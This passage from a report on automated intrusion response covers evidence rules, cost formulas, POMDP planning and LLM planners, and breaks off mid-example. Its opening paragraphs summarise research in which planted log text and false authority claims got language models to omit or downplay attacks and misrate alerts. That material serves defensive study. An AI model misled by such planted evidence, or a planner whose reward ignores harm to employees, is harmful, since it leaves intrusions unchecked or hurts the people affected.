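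Pandey and Bhujang found the same pattern when they tried to make a model overlook attacks. Direct commands to call an attack harmless never worked on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, but false claims of authority worked on 68% of malicious log entries when the model had no defences. Asking for a summary was riskier than asking for a verdict. Text that imitated the log's own structure corrupted 96% of summaries, usually by getting the model to leave out the attack or play it down. It still corrupted 38% with the strongest defence they tried.

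The problem remains in some newer models. In *StateFence*, Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) planted evidence and then asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, to rate the severity of alerts. Without defences, the models gave the wrong rating in 27–56% of cases, including some they would have got wrong anyway. In 19–25% of cases, a model was right on the clean evidence but wrong after the planted text was added.

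Removing the suspicious text made the results worse, with wrong ratings in 41–73% of cases. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares think the filter also removed context the model needed. A malicious web address, for example, is both a danger to the model and evidence of the attack.

### Requiring evidence, and what it costs in time

One remedy is to sort evidence by who could have written it. OpenSec labels each item as untrusted, corroborated or verified. A designer could let untrusted material, such as the text of an email, start an investigation but never justify containment by itself. Looking up a trusted record usually takes little time, but the company has to keep that record where an intruder can't change it.

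Designers can also require the agent to have two independent sources before it acts. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares block high-risk actions unless the model cites at least two distinct sources. With this rule and a filter for planted instructions, the share of failed response recommendations fell from 6–13% to 0–5%. They didn't test the rule alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the rule. Two sources with different labels may not be independent, and an attacker who can write to several logs can plant matching evidence in each. For the payroll server, the detector and the login service make a better pair than two logs stored on the server itself, because an intruder on the server might alter both logs.

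Requiring two sources to agree before taking a stronger action needs no extra calls to the language model, so it adds little delay when both sources are already available. The larger drawback arises when only one sensor has detected a real intrusion. The agent then has to wait or choose a milder action, and the intruder keeps whatever access remains open.

A third rule would require the agent, before acting, to confirm from a trusted record that its command targets the machine the evidence concerns, and to look for an innocent explanation such as planned maintenance. In OpenSec, the best model did a trusted check before only 54% of its containment actions. Barnes measured how often models checked but did not require them to, so the study doesn't show how many mistakes a compulsory check would prevent. A compulsory check has to run in software that can refuse the model's command, because planted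 text might lead the model to ignore a written instruction.

Asking a model to review its own conclusion is a poor way to check it. In one of the designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. They got better results when separate agents did the review. An investigator proposes a verdict, a challenger looks for contradictions and missing evidence without seeing the investigator's private reasoning, and a judge decides. In one case, the investigator was 95% confident that seven logins in three minutes were an attack. The challenger pointed out that none had failed and that all came from one internal address, as they would if an email program kept reconnecting. The judge correctly dismissed the alert.

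This arrangement cut the share of missed attack alerts to 3.1% and took an average of 12.7 seconds per alert. The judge overturned 31 proposed verdicts, all correctly. A smaller trial did not confirm that the challenger helped, but it showed that removing the judge made results worse. The system also requires more evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it to a human analyst, which is sensible when the analyst reviews the alert before any action is taken. If an agent isolates servers itself, wrongly acting can do more harm than wrongly dismissing an alert, so the stricter test may need to apply to acting.

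Whether a check is worth its delay depends on how fast the intruder moves. Intruders took 29 minutes on average to spread in 2025, but the fastest recorded case took 27 seconds, and a 12.7-second check would use almost half of that. More elaborate deliberation can use up most of even the average time. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) took 20 minutes on average to produce a five-action plan.

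In theory, there is a best length of time to wait before acting on an alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats this delay as something to calculate, since acting on every alert wastes effort on false alarms and ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. The best policy was hard to put into practice, but in simulations a simpler, short-sighted version did better than common rules such as acting after a fixed number of alerts.

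The FBI wants organisations to settle the conditions for automatic action in advance, and these can include how much evidence the agent needs. The payroll company might let its agent watch the server or end a session after one alert, but require a second sign from another system before it isolates anything. Checking the login service takes seconds and raises the estimated chance of an intrusion to 60%. A phone call to the administrator might settle the question, but only if they answer before the intruder has finished.

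## Scoring actions by loss prevented and disruption caused

The payroll company's agent now estimates a 60% chance of an intrusion. To choose an action, it also has to estimate how much loss each action would prevent and how much disruption and expense it would cause the company. The disruption and expense together make up the action's response cost.

### Which services an action would stop

Early response systems did not weigh the loss an action would prevent against the disruption it would cause. They chose responses from a lookup table, which gave the same answer whether the machine was idle or running payroll. In *Evaluating the impact of automated intrusion response mechanisms* (2002), Toth and Kruegel argued that a new firewall rule can also hurt legitimate users, and that a response may do more damage than the attack. They replaced the table with a model of the network and an algorithm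 that calculates how each response would affect its users and services. The system picks the response that hurts legitimate users least among those that meet the security requirements.

That rule requires someone to set a minimum level of security. If they set it too high, even the least disruptive response that meets it may cause greater losses than the attack would. In *Ex-SDF*, Kheir, Cuppens-Boulahia and colleagues make the related point that the losses from a response mean little until compared with the losses from the intrusion.

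Kheir, Debar and colleagues (2009), in *Cost evaluation for intrusion response using dependency graphs*, point out that harm to one service, whether from an attack or the response to it, often reaches the services that depend on it. They represent these dependencies as a graph and use it to trace how the harm spreads.

A graph with three nodes is enough to see how this works. Suppose the payroll server feeds the payment run, which sends the wages to the bank. The payment run in turn feeds a client portal, where the 200 firms check that the wages have gone out. Losing the payment run for a day would cost the company $50,000 in refunded fees, overtime and contract penalties, and losing the portal would cost it $20,000. (As before, all the payroll numbers are invented.) The payment run can't work without the server, and the portal loses half its use without the payment run. Isolating the server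 for the day therefore costs:

(1.0 × $50,000) + (1.0 × 0.5 × $20,000) = $60,000

The server earns nothing by itself, so a system that scored only the isolated machine would have put the cost at zero. Blocking unfamiliar addresses does the same damage, but only if the payment run needs a new address. If the company puts the chance of that at one in three, the expected cost is $20,000. A standby server that could take over the payment run would make isolation much cheaper, so the graph should include one if it exists.

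The same graph can also represent the effects of the intrusion. An intruder who changes account numbers on the server ruins the payment run even though every machine stays up. *A service dependency model for cost-sensitive intrusion response*, which Kheir and three colleagues published in 2010, criticises earlier methods for concentrating on availability (whether a service is running) and neglecting confidentiality and integrity (whether its data stays secret and correct). A method with that bias will measure all the disruption from isolating a server but very little of the harm from leaving a thief on it.

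### The expected-loss rule

With these costs, the basic rule takes only a line or two of algebra. Let p be the chance that the intrusion is real, L the loss it would cause, e the share of that loss an action would avert, and c the response cost. If the company does nothing, it expects to lose p × L. If it acts, it expects to lose p × (1 − e) × L, and it also pays c whether or not there was an intruder. Acting is cheaper when:

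p × L > p × (1 − e) × L + c

which simplifies to:

p × e × L > c

The difference between the two sides is the action's net benefit. For the payroll company, p is 0.6 and L is $500,000, which counts only the company's own losses.

| Action | Share of loss averted (e) | Response cost (c) | Expected loss averted | Net benefit | Better than watching when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 | – |
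| Revoke the account's sessions | 50% | $5,000 | $150,000 | $145,000 | 2% |
| Block unfamiliar addresses | 70% | $20,000 | $210,000 | $190,000 | 5.7% |
| Isolate the server | 95% | $60,000 | $285,000 | $225,000 | 12.6% |

Isolation comes out best. The last column is the response cost divided by e × L, and it can mislead, because an action that beats watching may still lose to something milder. At 13%, isolating the server is slightly better than doing nothing, but revoking the sessions is better still. Comparing every pair of actions gives these ranges:

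- below 2%, watch;
- from 2% to 15%, revoke the sessions;
- from 15% to 32%, block unfamiliar addresses;
- above 32%, isolate the server.

The second sign of an intrusion changes the decision. After the detector's alert alone, the chance that the server was compromised was 28%, and blocking was worth more than isolation ($78,000 against $73,000). The suspicious login raised the chance to 60%, which is high enough to justify isolating the server. The base rate matters just as much. If only 2 in 1,000 servers were compromised, the alert alone would mean a 4% chance, which would justify no more than revoking the sessions.

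At 60%, isolation still ranks first if the loss from an intrusion is only $270,000, or if isolation costs $90,000. The ranking is more sensitive to the share of loss averted. Blocking would score slightly higher if isolation averted 83% of the loss instead of 95%, and isolation could easily avert that little if a malicious program is already running on the server.

The rule also simplifies by charging the full $60,000 against isolation even when the intrusion is real. A real intruder might have stopped the payment run anyway, and the company would then be counting some of the same disruption twice.

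Many automated systems use one confidence cut-off for every case, which is hard to reconcile with this rule. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated such a system on 73 attack cases. When a language model was at least 80% confident that an alert was malicious, the system isolated the target at once. It closed any alert the model judged benign and sent the rest to a person. The system contained attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 when a person reviewed everything. But it contained only 17 cases, compared with 32 under human review, partly because it had closed alerts about some real attacks. It also took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless targets, such as an engineer who was working on an incident.

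Raising the cut-off to 95% reduced wrongful actions from 2 to 1.3 a day and correct ones from 14 to 12.7. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much disruption a wrongful isolation causes and how much loss a fast, correct one prevents, which differ from machine to machine. For the payroll company, both cut-offs would be far too strict for revoking a session and would rule out isolating the server at 60%, where isolation has the highest net benefit.

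### Return on response investment

Kheir and colleagues' 2010 work also introduced a formula that puts these costs into a single percentage, the return on response investment, or RORI:

RORI = 100 × [(ICb − RC) − OC] / (CD + OC)

Gonzalez-Granadillo, Ponchel and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Technical and Financial Impacts for Countermeasure Selection*, define its terms as follows:

- ICb, the intrusion impact, is the loss when nobody responds.
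- RC, the combined impact, is the loss from the intrusion and the response together.
- OC, the operating cost, is what it takes to set up and deploy the response.
- CD, the collateral damage, is any cost that the response adds and that is unrelated to the intrusion.

The action with the highest percentage wins. For isolating the payroll server, ICb is 0.6 × $500,000, or $300,000, and RC is the 5% of it that isolation would not avert, or $15,000. Treating the whole response cost as operating cost gives a RORI of 375%. Blocking scores 950% and revoking the sessions 2,900%, so the ratio puts the three actions in exactly the opposite order to their net benefits. (Treating the response cost as collateral damage changes the percentages a little but not the order.)

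Revoking the sessions returns $29 for every dollar it costs, but the company can't spend another $55,000 revoking the same sessions. A ratio is useful for dividing a fixed budget among many purchases, but an agent that has to pick one action should compare the total gain from each.

Collateral damage also appears only in the denominator. Suppose a response prevents $10,000 of loss, costs nothing to run and causes $100,000 of collateral damage. Unless the combined impact already includes that damage, the response scores +10%, even though the company ends up $90,000 worse off.

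The developers of the index had other complaints. Gonzalez Granadillo, Garcia-Alfaro and Debar (2015), in *Using a 3D Geometrical Model to Improve Accuracy*, list three. Absolute values for ICb and RC are hard to estimate, while a ratio between them is easier. The formula breaks down when the choice is to do nothing, since there are then no costs to divide by. And it takes no account of the size of the organisation's infrastructure. *Individual countermeasure selection based on the return on response investment index* set out a replacement designed to compare each countermeasure with doing nothing:

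RORI = 100 × [(ALE × RM) − ARC] / (ARC + AIV)

ALE, the annual loss expectancy, is the yearly loss from this kind of attack without countermeasures. RM, the risk mitigation, is the share of that loss a countermeasure prevents. ARC, the annual response cost, combines the operating cost and collateral damage from the old formula. AIV, the annual infrastructure value, is what the organisation spends on equipment, staff and services regardless of how it responds to the attack. Doing nothing now scores zero. Collateral damage is now in the numerator as well as the denominator, so harmful responses no longer get positive scores.

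An example from Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues shows that the trouble with ratios remains. A company with 2,700 workstations finds malware on one of them. The expected loss is €100,000 a year and the infrastructure value is €75,000.

| Option | Yearly cost | Risk mitigation | RORI | Net yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | €0 | 0% | 0% | €0 |
| Protect the infected machine | €17 | 1% | 1.31% | about €1,000 |
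| Protect 1,100 more machines | €18,700 | 39% | 21.66% | €20,300 |
| Protect all 1,800 unprotected machines | €40,600 | 65% | 21.11% | €24,400 |

Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues choose to protect 1,100 machines because that option has the highest RORI. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows that protecting every machine would save €4,100 more. The choice also depends on the infrastructure value, which is unrelated to the malware. If that value were €90,000 instead of €75,000, protecting every machine would have the highest RORI, although neither the expected loss nor the cost of protection would have changed.

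Yearly averages suit a purchase such as antivirus licences, which protect a company all year. But an agent deciding whether to contain an intruder needs the chance that the alert it is looking at is true, and the replacement formula has no term for that.

### Where the numbers come from

The percentages often look more precise than the inputs behind them. Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues take the losses from a scale on which a "minor" loss of assets means $1,000 and a "serious" one means $1,000,000. A "low" likelihood means once a year and a "high" one means twelve times a year. They run simulations that vary the values within each level, but someone still has to choose the level. They report that three to four hours of discussion with a company, plus simple simulations, are enough to estimate every input.

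They calculate the antivirus software's effectiveness by multiplying three scores. The software caught 80% of the malware in tests, and it earns 100% for running for a month without faults. It gets 60% for updating weekly, on a scale where daily updates earn 100% and monthly ones 20%. The product is 48%, which they round to 50%. The 80% was measured, but the 60% comes from a conventional scale, and a different scale would change the result. They concede that subjective values for effectiveness "would ruin the effort to rationalize the RORI result".

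Debar (2015), in the slides *Towards a Quantitative Approach to Attack Response*, also lists accurate estimation among the method's limits. The slides apply the index to a mobile money service where attackers are taking over accounts. The cost of limiting a customer to one transaction at a time is €20 on one slide and €35 on another.

The arithmetic is still useful when the inputs are rough, since a fixed table of responses relies on the same guesses without stating them. But a gap of half a percentage point, as in the antivirus example, is far too small to decide between two options. A designer can vary each input over its plausible range and see whether the top-ranked option changes. If it does, the option that is easier to undo may be the sensible choice.

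### Whose losses count as collateral damage

RORI mostly leaves out harm to outside parties, even though it includes collateral damage, which in military usage means harm to bystanders. Debar defines collateral damage as a cost that the countermeasure adds. To illustrate an indirect cost, Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues imagine a service that asks suspicious users an extra security question, and some legitimate users get annoyed and leave. The formula counts the business the organisation loses but not the users' trouble.

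Gonzalez Granadillo and colleagues (2015) use a similar phrase, "potential collateral damage", in a different sense. They represent systems, attacks and countermeasures as volumes in a three-dimensional space of users, connections and resources. Potential collateral damage is the part of the defended system that a countermeasure covers but the attack doesn't reach. It measures how much of an organisation's own system a response touches unnecessarily, and doesn't include effects on people outside that system.

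Toth and Kruegel come closest to including outsiders, because their "legitimate users" could be customers, but their model covers only the entities in one network.

Some harm to third parties also costs the defender money. The annual loss expectancy includes legal costs, damage to reputation and revenue from lost clients. If 50 of the payroll company's clients left after a missed payday, the company could count the lost fees. But if an employee has to pay a late fee on their rent, that fee adds nothing to the $60,000 unless the employee sues, so the score needs a separate term for harm to third parties.

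### Ranking without money

A company that can't estimate the cost of a day without its payroll server may still be able to judge that the server matters more than the staff canteen's website. Survivor's verbal labels express this kind of comparison, and several systems use scores instead of sums of money.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) rates every machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. An outside party that had also designed the network's functions supplied the ratings. The defending agent loses points equal to a machine's confidentiality rating when an attacker reads its data, and equal to its integrity rating when the attacker alters the data. Shutting down the machine's application deducts points equal to the machine's availability rating, and restricting its connections deducts half as many.

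Ratings like these are quicker to collect than sums of money, but adding them up still requires assumptions about relative value. The formula treats a machine rated 5 as five times as important as one rated 1, and a point of secrecy as worth the same as a point of uptime, although the people who gave the ratings may not have meant either.

Vieira, Koch and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomic Intrusion Response in Distributed Computing using Big Data*, divide an action's chance of success by its cost and duration:

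score = chance of success / (cost + time + 1)

They first rescale cost and time to run from 0 to 1. In their example, a system detects two attacks at once and adds up each action's scores against both. One action has a 10% chance of stopping the first attack and a 50% chance of stopping the second, and its total score is 0.275. Another has chances of 20% and 40% but takes longer, and its total is 0.251, so the system chooses the action that scored 0.275.

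This formula has a strong bias towards acting. Its denominator can only range from 1 to 3, so even the slowest and most expensive action keeps a third of its score. Doing nothing has no chance of success and scores zero, so any action with some chance of working beats it, however disruptive. The formula also omits the size of the loss, so an agent using it would respond in the same way to a nuisance on a test machine and a thief on the payroll server if the chances of success and the costs were equal.

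An agent can delay combining the scores by first discarding dominated options, as Survivor does. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Options that no other option dominates are called Pareto-efficient.

Debar's mobile money example has nine options. Asking customers for an additional proof of identity prevents 77% of the loss for €50 a year. Deactivating the suspect accounts prevents 68% for €55, so it is worse on both counts. Removing every option that is worse than another in this way leaves three: doing nothing, limiting customers to one transaction at a time (64% for €20) and asking for additional proof. If the transaction limit costs €35, the figure on the other slide, two more options remain.

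Discarding dominated options doesn't always narrow the choice. None of the payroll company's four actions can be discarded, because each one that prevents more loss also causes more disruption. Choosing among them therefore requires another criterion.

A 2017 extension of the return index, which Télécom SudParis' *RORI website* lists among its later versions, estimates a response's financial return separately from its chance of disrupting the organisation's work in the short, medium and long term. It compares each plan with the best available result on each of these four measures, then chooses the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. In a trial with data from an electricity distributor, it compared 797 combinations of actions. The plan with the best financial return scored 97 on that measure but had a 41% chance of disrupting the company's work in the short term. The compromise plan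 it chose scored 83 and had an 11% chance.

The method finds a seemingly good trade-off, giving up 15% of the return to cut the risk by almost three-quarters, by treating equal shortfalls on every measure as equally bad. That is a value judgement, and a hospital would probably not accept it when one of the measures is the chance of losing its records system.

The disruption estimates also came partly from network traffic, on the assumption that a machine depends most on the machines that send it the most data. On payday, the file listing whom the bank should pay may be tiny compared with the day's backups, so a model built this way could greatly underestimate how much the payment run depends on that file.

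### Scores for a language-model agent

Some recent designs put a scoring formula after a language model, so that the model interprets the incident but doesn't choose the response. Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, describe one. A language model suggests several explanations for an alert. Software then checks each explanation against a map of the network and its users' privileges, and discards those that could not have happened there. A formula ranks the possible actions:

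score = (0.7 × containment) − (0.3 × business impact)

Containment and business impact are each scored from 0 to 1, and an organisation can change the weight given to each score. Plans with a high projected impact go to a human analyst, while others can run automatically.

Roy and Singh demonstrated the system on a single case, with login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory and an artificial network of 50 machines. An attacker had phished a finance analyst's password and was trying to reach a database server that the analyst had never used. GPT-4 suggested a stolen login (confidence 0.74), abuse of login tickets to gain more privileges (0.52) and a harmless misconfiguration (0.21). The scores for the actions were:

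| Action | Containment | Business impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the analyst's workstation | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 |
| Disable the analyst's account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 |
| Keep watching | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.105 |

AgentSOC recommended isolating the workstation. The whole process took about 506 milliseconds, 480 of them in the language model, so a scoring step adds almost no delay.

The demonstration provides little evidence about whether the scores lead to good choices, because the business impact figures came from simplified rules of thumb and the system only simulated its response. The case was also a weak test of the weights. Isolating the workstation contains more and disrupts less than disabling the account, so it would score higher with any weights. Watching would outscore isolation only if business impact counted more than five times as much as containment.

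More worryingly, the software discarded the innocent explanation because the map showed no service or scheduled task linked to the analyst's account. The map may be out of date, so a missing entry is only weak evidence against a harmless cause. With that explanation discarded, the score does not reflect the chance of a false positive.

The payroll company's figures are a harder test because its stronger actions cost more. The table shows the results of applying four formulas to them. In the last two columns, the share of loss averted is used in place of both the chance of success and containment, and each cost is expressed as a fraction of the $60,000 cost of isolation. Time is left out.

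| Action | Net benefit | Original RORI | Vieira and colleagues | Roy and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | $0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Revoke the account's sessions | $145,000 | **2,900%** | 0.462 | 0.325 |
| Block unfamiliar addresses | $190,000 | 950% | **0.525** | **0.390** |
| Isolate the server | **$225,000** | 375% | 0.475 | 0.365 |

The formulas recommend three different actions from the same estimates. With AgentSOC, equal weights favour revoking the sessions, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 favour isolating the server. The expected-loss rule needs no such weights because it measures both the loss prevented and the disruption caused in dollars. It is also the only one of the four whose recommendation here changes with the chance of an intrusion. At a 4% chance, it recommends only revoking the sessions, while the two formulas on the right still recommend blocking the server's traffic.

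## Planning several actions in sequence

At a 60% chance of an intrusion, the expected-loss rule favours isolating the payroll server. But the rule scores each action as if the agent could never act again. In practice, the agent can take a mild action, learn more and take a stronger one ten minutes later, though an intruder can also act during those ten minutes.

### Why the best single action can be a poor first move

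Suppose that a phone call to the server's administrator would settle within ten minutes whether there is an intruder, and that an intruder would do another $40,000 of damage in that time. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.) The agent could follow any of three plans:

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Isolate the server at once | $75,000 |
| Call, and isolate only if there is an intruder | $75,000 |
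| Revoke the account's sessions, call, and isolate only if there is an intruder | $68,000 |

Isolating the server immediately costs $60,000 in disruption whether or not there is an intruder. If there is one, it costs another $25,000, because isolation prevents only 95% of the $500,000 loss. Calling first avoids disrupting a clean server, but the extra damage an intruder does in the meantime cancels out the saving. Revoking the sessions before calling is better than either plan if it halves that extra damage, even though revoking the sessions ranked only third of four when the agent could take a single action.

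The intruder's reaction can reverse this result. An intruder who is suddenly signed out may realise they have been noticed and start encrypting files through a program already on the server. If that raised the extra damage to $60,000, the plan would cost $92,000, and isolating at once would be better.

Isolation can also end the chance to learn where else the intruder is. The intruder may control a second machine, and the only sign of that may be its traffic with the payroll server, which stops once the server is isolated.

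### A model with a hidden state

Researchers often treat such problems as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the agent can't see the true situation directly. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action, not on how the situation arose. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, a doctoral thesis from KTH in Stockholm, applies the model to intrusions. Its main parts are:

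- the hidden state s, here whether the server is clean or compromised;
- the actions a, such as watching or isolating;
- the transition probability f(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s becomes s′ after action a;
- the observations o, such as alerts and log entries, and their probability z(o | s) in each state;
- the reward r(s, a), which is negative when an action or a state costs something;
- the belief b(s), the probability that the agent currently gives to each state.

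After each action and observation, the agent updates its belief:

b′(s′) = z(o | s′) × Σ b(s) f(s′ | s, a) / (the same product added up over all states)

The sum runs over the possible earlier states s. This is Bayes' theorem with one extra step, because the state may have changed since the last observation.

For the payroll server, take a starting belief of 60% and let the agent watch for five minutes. Suppose that a clean server has a 1% chance of being compromised in that time and that a compromised one stays compromised. Before any new evidence, the belief rises to 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.01), or 60.4%. The server then contacts an unfamiliar address, which happens in 50% of five-minute periods on compromised servers and 10% on clean ones. The new belief is:

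(0.604 × 0.5) / (0.604 × 0.5 + 0.396 × 0.1) = 0.302 / 0.3416 ≈ 88%

If the server had contacted no such address, the belief would have fallen to 46%. But the one-step ranking favours isolation at any belief above 32%, so the agent would isolate the server in both cases, and five minutes of watching would only give the intruder more time. It would take three quiet periods in a row to bring the belief below 32%. The phone call is more useful because its answer can rule out isolation.

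In Hammar's version of the model, the observation probabilities depend on the hidden state but not on the action, so the model can't represent the information that the agent loses by isolating a machine. A designer could make these probabilities depend on the action as well, but would then have to estimate how much information the agent loses with each action.

The number of joint states also grows quickly with the number of machines, and twenty machines that can each be clean or compromised have more than a million. Finding the best plan for a POMDP is far harder than updating a belief. Practical methods therefore use the problem's structure to narrow the search.

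### When to stop investigating

The choice between investigating and containing is a stopping problem, in which the agent decides at each step whether to continue or to stop and act. The phone call shows why the answer is often a threshold on belief. If p is the chance of an intrusion and D is the damage an intruder does during the call, calling is better than isolating at once when:

(1 − p) × $60,000 > p × D

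The left side is the disruption the company expects to avoid by not isolating a clean server, and the right side is the damage it expects from waiting. As p rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so they are equal only at p = 60,000 / (60,000 + D). If D is $20,000, the agent should call first when p is below 75%. A faster intruder does more damage during the wait, which raises D and lowers this threshold. If D is $120,000, the agent should call first only when p is below 33%.

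Hammar proves a similar result for an agent that can stop several times and takes a defensive action at each stop. An intrusion begins at a random moment. The agent earns points for each step the service runs and for acting against a real intrusion, and loses points for each step an intrusion lasts. Under certain assumptions, the best strategy is to take the next action whenever the agent's belief that an intrusion is under way passes a threshold. The threshold never falls as the agent uses up its actions, so the last action requires at least as much evidence as the first.

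One assumption is that an intrusion does more harm per step than the service is worth. Another is, roughly, that higher alert counts are consistently stronger evidence of an intrusion. An attacker could violate the second assumption by working quietly, or by flooding the network with false alarms before going silent.

### Results on a virtual network

Hammar tested the method on a virtual copy of a network with 31 servers. Simulated clients used its services, while scripted attackers scanned for weaknesses, guessed passwords and exploited known flaws. Every 30 seconds, the agent received counts of severe alerts, milder warnings and login attempts. The counts during attacks mostly overlapped with those during normal use, so a single reading often gave little indication of whether an attack was under way.

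The agent could take up to three actions in a fixed order: recovering compromised accounts, dropping traffic from addresses that the detector had flagged, and blocking all incoming traffic. It learned its thresholds over 10,000 simulated incidents, which took about four hours. On the virtual network, it stopped nearly all the intrusions and rarely acted before one began. It did better than both a rule that acted on any alert and the intrusion detector Snort in its blocking mode. In simulation, it beat a standard method with a single fixed threshold of 75%.

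Hammar trained a separate strategy for each of the three attackers and tested it against that same attacker, who always followed the same script. These conditions favoured the agent, but it still acted too early more often against the two attackers who triggered fewer alerts.

In a later experiment in the thesis, the attacker and the defender took turns improving their strategies against each other, and the defender could act up to seven times. The simpler rules got worse as the attacker learned, while the trained defender improved. The attacker did best when the defender's belief was around 25%. Hammar attributes this to the defender being unsure at that point, but not so suspicious that it uses up its actions before the attack starts.

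Every strategy in this experiment also blocked some client traffic, because clients set off false alarms. The rule that acted on any alert blocked the most client traffic. The trained defender blocked slightly more of it than Snort, but it also blocked the most attacker traffic. That is a reasonable trade-off if the blocked clients can try again a minute later, but the experiment doesn't show how much the interruption harmed them.

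In another paper in the thesis, the agent chooses which action to take as well as when. The paper divides the network into parts that the agent can solve separately, which keeps the problem manageable. Hammar did not run any of these strategies on a live network, and each one suits only the network it was trained for.

### How a reward function produces a ranking

Reinforcement learning ranks actions by estimating the long-run value of each one. The value of taking action a in state s, usually written Q, is:

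Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ f(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)

J(s′) is the value of continuing as well as possible from the next state s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When the state is hidden, the agent uses its belief about the state instead. The agent ranks actions by their Q values, so a mild action can come first if it leads to better choices later.

An agent can learn these values without knowing the probabilities. In Q-learning, a common method, it tries an action and moves its estimate of that action's value part of the way towards the result. Suppose its estimate for isolating the payroll server is −$70,000. In one simulated incident, isolation costs $60,000 and leads to a state worth −$25,000, for a total of −$85,000. With a step size of 0.1 and no discount, the new estimate is −$71,500. If 60% of the simulated incidents are real intrusions, the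 estimate will eventually settle near −$75,000, which matches the $75,000 cost of isolating at once in the table of plans.

The reward function therefore determines when the agent acts as well as what it does. In one of Hammar's worked examples, a running service earns 1 point per step, an intrusion costs 1.1, and stopping an intrusion earns 1. There is a 1% chance per step that an intrusion begins, and stopping ends the service. With belief b, waiting one more step before stopping changes the expected score by:

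1 − 1.1b + 0.01 × (1 − b)

This is positive when the agent's belief that there is an intrusion is below about 91%, so the agent should keep the service running until it is almost certain of one. The designer chooses the loss, and doubling it from 1.1 to 2.2 lowers the threshold to 46%, even though the evidence and the attacker are the same.

A loss that the designer leaves out of the reward has no effect on the agent's choice. Suppose that the payroll company can either isolate its server, which stops the wages of 10,000 people, or first rent a standby server that pays everyone. Each plan costs $60,000 in total, and both stop the intruder equally well. If the reward counts only the company's losses, both plans have the same value, and the agent has no reason to choose the one that pays the employees. If the standby plan cost $60,001, a fully trained agent would stop the wages every time.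 More training would not help, because the reward omits the employees' losses. Subtracting w × h from the reward, where h is the harm to the employees and w is its weight, would make the standby plan score higher at equal cost for any w above zero.

Hammar's reward includes clients only as a fixed number of points for each step in which the service runs, so an hour's interruption loses the same number of points at midnight as on payday. In the experiments with an adapting attacker, the attacker's goal is assumed to be the exact opposite of the defender's. This is a sensible worst case for the losses included in the score, but it leaves out an attacker who aims to hurt the company's customers.

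### A language model that simulates its responses

These methods need a simulator or measured probabilities for the network they defend. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) point out in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* that accurate simulators are rarely available. Even CAGE-2, a standard simulated benchmark, has only around 20 attacker actions and countermeasures. Hammar et al. instead trained a fairly small language model on 68,000 incidents paired with responses, and had it predict the consequences of several possible actions before choosing one. On logs from published incidents, its recoveries were up to 22% shorter than those of much larger general models.

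Their system also looks up current information about the threat. In their example, without this information the model can only suggest isolating a machine that has a newly discovered flaw, but after looking up the flaw it suggests a specific fix. A lack of information can therefore lead a planner to choose a more disruptive action than necessary.

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, from February 2026, develops the idea further. Its planner describes the recovery with six yes-or-no questions: whether the defender has contained the attack, understood its scope, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, fixed the weakness and restored the service. It then works as follows:

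1. It estimates the six answers from logs and alerts, and guesses the attacker's tactics.
2. It proposes three possible actions.
3. It predicts how each action would change the six answers and what alerts would follow.
4. It simulates three complete recoveries for each action and averages the time they take.
5. It chooses the action with the shortest average.
6. It compares the real alerts with its predictions. If they differ greatly, it asks a larger model, GPT-5.2, for a better guess about the attacker's tactics.

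The planner uses a model with 14 billion parameters, trained on 50,000 examples. The model predicted all six answers correctly on 98% of 17,600 test examples. Its predictions of false alarms during normal activity scored only 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for the most common kinds of attack. The low score matters because the planner relies on predicted alerts to detect when its theory is wrong.

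The agent recovered up to 23% faster than DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on four public collections of attack logs, with a similar failure rate. Removing the training or the simulated recoveries made its results clearly worse, while removing the comparison with real alerts made only a small difference.

The 23% saving is measured in abstract units of time, not minutes. Every action takes one unit, whether it is reading a log or rebuilding a server. An action that GPT-5.2 judges unnecessary takes one more, and a failed recovery counts as 20. GPT-5.2 also helped the planner during the incident and then graded the results, while the three competitors were older models.

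The planner's simulations also leave out much of what makes sequences difficult. Its instructions allow each of the six answers to change from no to yes but never back, so a simulated attacker can't break out again after containment. They also give containment as the ideal first step, which largely predetermines the choice between investigating and containing. The model is told to avoid unnecessary disruption to services, but the score counts only time, so it doesn't penalise a plan that stops everyone's wages from being paid.

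### Rehearsing the response on a copy of the network

An agent can improve on predicted consequences by first testing actions somewhere safe. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, August 2026) pairs a decision-theoretic planner with a digital twin, a virtual copy of the affected network. The planner chooses which machine to recover next, and a language model plans how to recover it.

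To choose which machine to recover, the system first estimates how the attack could spread. A language model guesses the attacker's techniques, and the system tests each one on the copy to find how likely it is to carry the attack from one machine to another. The system then simulates different recovery orders. A machine of little value may come first if it links two compromised parts of the network.

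The cost of an order is the time spent on the current machine plus a penalty for keeping important machines waiting. Suppose that the current machine takes 10 minutes, a payroll server with an importance of 0.5 is second in line and a backup server with an importance of 0.2 is third. If the penalty has a weight of 0.5, the cost is:

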